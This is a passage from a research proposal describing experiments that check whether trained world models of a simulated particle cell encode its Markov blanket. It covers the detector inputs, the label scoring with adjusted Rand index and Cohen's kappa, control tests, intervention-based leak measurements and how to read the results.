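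We also need a cell without a blanket. This "leaky twin" would have the same 20 particles plus a direct force between the core and the outside, weak enough that the two cells look alike on video. DMBD will return labels for both cells, even though only one has a blanket.

We would then train a transformer and a recurrent model similar to DreamerV3 on videos of each cell, with five random initializations per model. We would leave out actions to remove one source of shared movement. Before running the detector, we should check that each model is faithful in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense. If we can't recover the core's position from the latent state, failing to find the core wouldn't be evidence against the detector.

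The same detector would then run on five descriptions of each cell:

| Input | One element is | What we would learn |
|---|---|---|
| True particles | A particle's position and velocity | Whether the detector can find this cell at all |
| Decoded output | A patch of the predicted image | Whether the model's predictions preserve the boundary |
| Hidden units | One number in the latent state | Whether the network's own coordinates match the cell |
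| Rotated hidden units | One number after a random rotation | Whether those coordinates matter |
| Slots | A vector meant for one particle | Whether finding the particles first helps |

For the transformer, we should add its patch tokens, which are the most promising elements for DMBD. The slots need a separately trained encoder, and 20 particles may be too many for it, since Nam and colleagues used at most seven slots. Slot encoders can also reorder the slots between frames, so we would have to match them across frames. Otherwise, a reordering would look like a particle jumping out of the cell.

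### Scoring the labels

The correct labels belong to particles, so we have to translate every result into particle labels. A particle can take the label of the patch or slot that contains it. For hidden units, we could predict each particle's position relative to the cell's center from the external, blanket and internal units in turn, then give the particle the label of the group that predicts it best in new frames. Each group should supply the same number of components, or the largest group would have an advantage.

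Accuracy is a poor score because a detector can do well by giving everything the most common label. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by counting the pairs of particles that share a label and comparing that count with the number expected by chance.

Take eight particles. Particles 1 to 4 are external, 5 and 6 are blanket, and 7 and 8 are internal. There are 28 pairs, and in 8 of them both particles have the same true label. Now suppose the detector gets everything right except that it labels particle 6 internal. Its labels give 9 matching pairs, 7 of which also match in the truth. If we shuffled its labels at random, we would expect 8 × 9/28 = 2.57 pairs to match in both. The formula takes the average of 8 and 9 as the highest possible overlap:

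adjusted Rand index = (7 − 2.57)/(8.5 − 2.57) = 0.75

A perfect grouping scores 1, and random labels score 0 on average.

The index depends only on which particles are grouped together, so it ignores the groups' labels. This is fine if the detector swaps inside and outside, which DMBD can't distinguish when there is one object. But a detector that grouped the particles correctly and labelled the core as the blanket would also get a perfect score. We should therefore also report Cohen's kappa for whether each particle is in the blanket. Kappa is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the maximum amount by which it could.

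| Detector's result | Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index | Kappa for the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blanket particle labeled internal | 88% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Everything labeled external | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Blanket and internal swapped | 50% | 1 | −0.33 |

### Letting the method fail

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that a claim about a network's world model needs checks that the result isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Claims about blankets need the same checks, and four controls seem especially useful.

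One control is to run the detector on networks with random, untrained weights, which still pass on much of the image and keep its patches in place. If the detector finds the cell there too, training didn't create the boundary it found in the trained network.

One test is to shuffle the frames of each recording, which keeps every frame intact but destroys the dynamics. If the labels stay just as accurate, the detector is sorting particles by their appearance or position, which ordinary clustering could also do.

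One test is to fit the detector's model again with the forbidden couplings allowed, then compare the two versions on new recordings. New recordings are needed because extra couplings improve the fit to the original ones even when they aren't real. With four hidden dimensions each for the inside and outside, there are 32 extra couplings. If their true values are zero, estimating them from 1,000 time steps should lower the log probability of another 1,000 steps by about 16. A single real link with a partial correlation of 0.2 would raise it by about 20, more than offsetting that drop. The version with a blanket should therefore predict better for the cell and worse for its leaky twin, if the leak is strong enough. Predicting only one step ahead would limit the drift in DMBD's labels.

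A test could compare the labels from different training runs and from repeated fits to the same network. If the repeated fits disagree, the detector is unstable or there are several good partitions. If they agree within each network but not between networks, the networks probably encode the cell differently. Agreement alone doesn't establish a blanket, since all of Possati's runs agreed on data with almost no boundary.

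We should choose the number of roles, hidden dimensions and other settings using one set of simulations and score the detector on another. Otherwise, we could keep adjusting the settings until the detector found the cell we knew was there.

### Changing the inside

The labels could be right even if the network has no internal boundary, so we also need to change the latent state and see what happens. We replace the latents that the detector labels internal with values from another recording in which the blanket latents are similar. This makes it less likely that we create a combination the network never saw in training. Then we run the model forward with and without the change, using the same random draws and forcing the blanket latents to follow the same recorded path both times.

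If the blanket is real, the outside should be the same in both runs. We can measure any leak on a scale similar to that of Xie and colleagues:

leak = change in the outside latents / usual difference between the outside latents of two unrelated recordings

We need two comparisons to interpret the result. In the first, we let the blanket change freely. If the outside still doesn't change, the inside has no effect on it, so a leak of zero with the blanket held fixed isn't evidence that the blanket blocks anything. In the second, we hold fixed the same number of randomly chosen latents instead of the blanket. Suppose the leak is 0.30 with a free blanket, 0.25 with random latents held fixed and 0.02 with the blanket held fixed. Holding the blanket fixed then blocks about 93% of the effect, compared with about 17% for random latents. We should also change the outside and measure the leak into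 the inside.

How to run the test depends on the network. A transformer can read the old internal state from earlier frames, so we have to change the internal tokens in every frame still in its context. In a model like DreamerV3, the detector needs both the memory and the sampled variables, because any sampled variables we left out could carry information around the supposed blanket.

We can run the same test in the simulator by changing the core particles while holding both membrane layers on a fixed path. The leak is exactly zero for the cell and positive for its twin. A good world model should show the same difference.

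### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The detector fails on the true particles | The detector isn't good enough, and we learn nothing about world models |
| It works on the particles and decoded images but not on hidden units | The model predicts the cell, but single units are the wrong elements |
| It works on hidden units but not after rotation | The network's own coordinates line up with the cell |
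| It works equally well before and after rotation | The result doesn't depend on the network's coordinates, and may come from how we translate units into particle labels |
| It works only on slots | The slot encoder did the hard part by finding the particles |
| It works on untrained networks or shuffled frames | It found the layout of the image or a static grouping |
| The labels are right but the leak is large | The model represents the cell, but these latents aren't separate components |
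| The leak is small but the labels are wrong | The network has a separate component that isn't the cell |
| The results are the same for the cell and its twin | The detector or the network doesn't register the direct force |

The most convincing positive result would be accurate labels from the hidden units of several trained networks and poor labels from the rotated, untrained and shuffled versions. The leak would also have to be close to zero for the cell and clearly larger for its twin.

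If the detector failed on the hidden units, the network might still contain the boundary in other coordinates. We could use DSReg or A-JEPA to look for better coordinates, then repeat the test. We would have to choose them without looking at the blanket scores, since a free choice of rotation can create a blanket.
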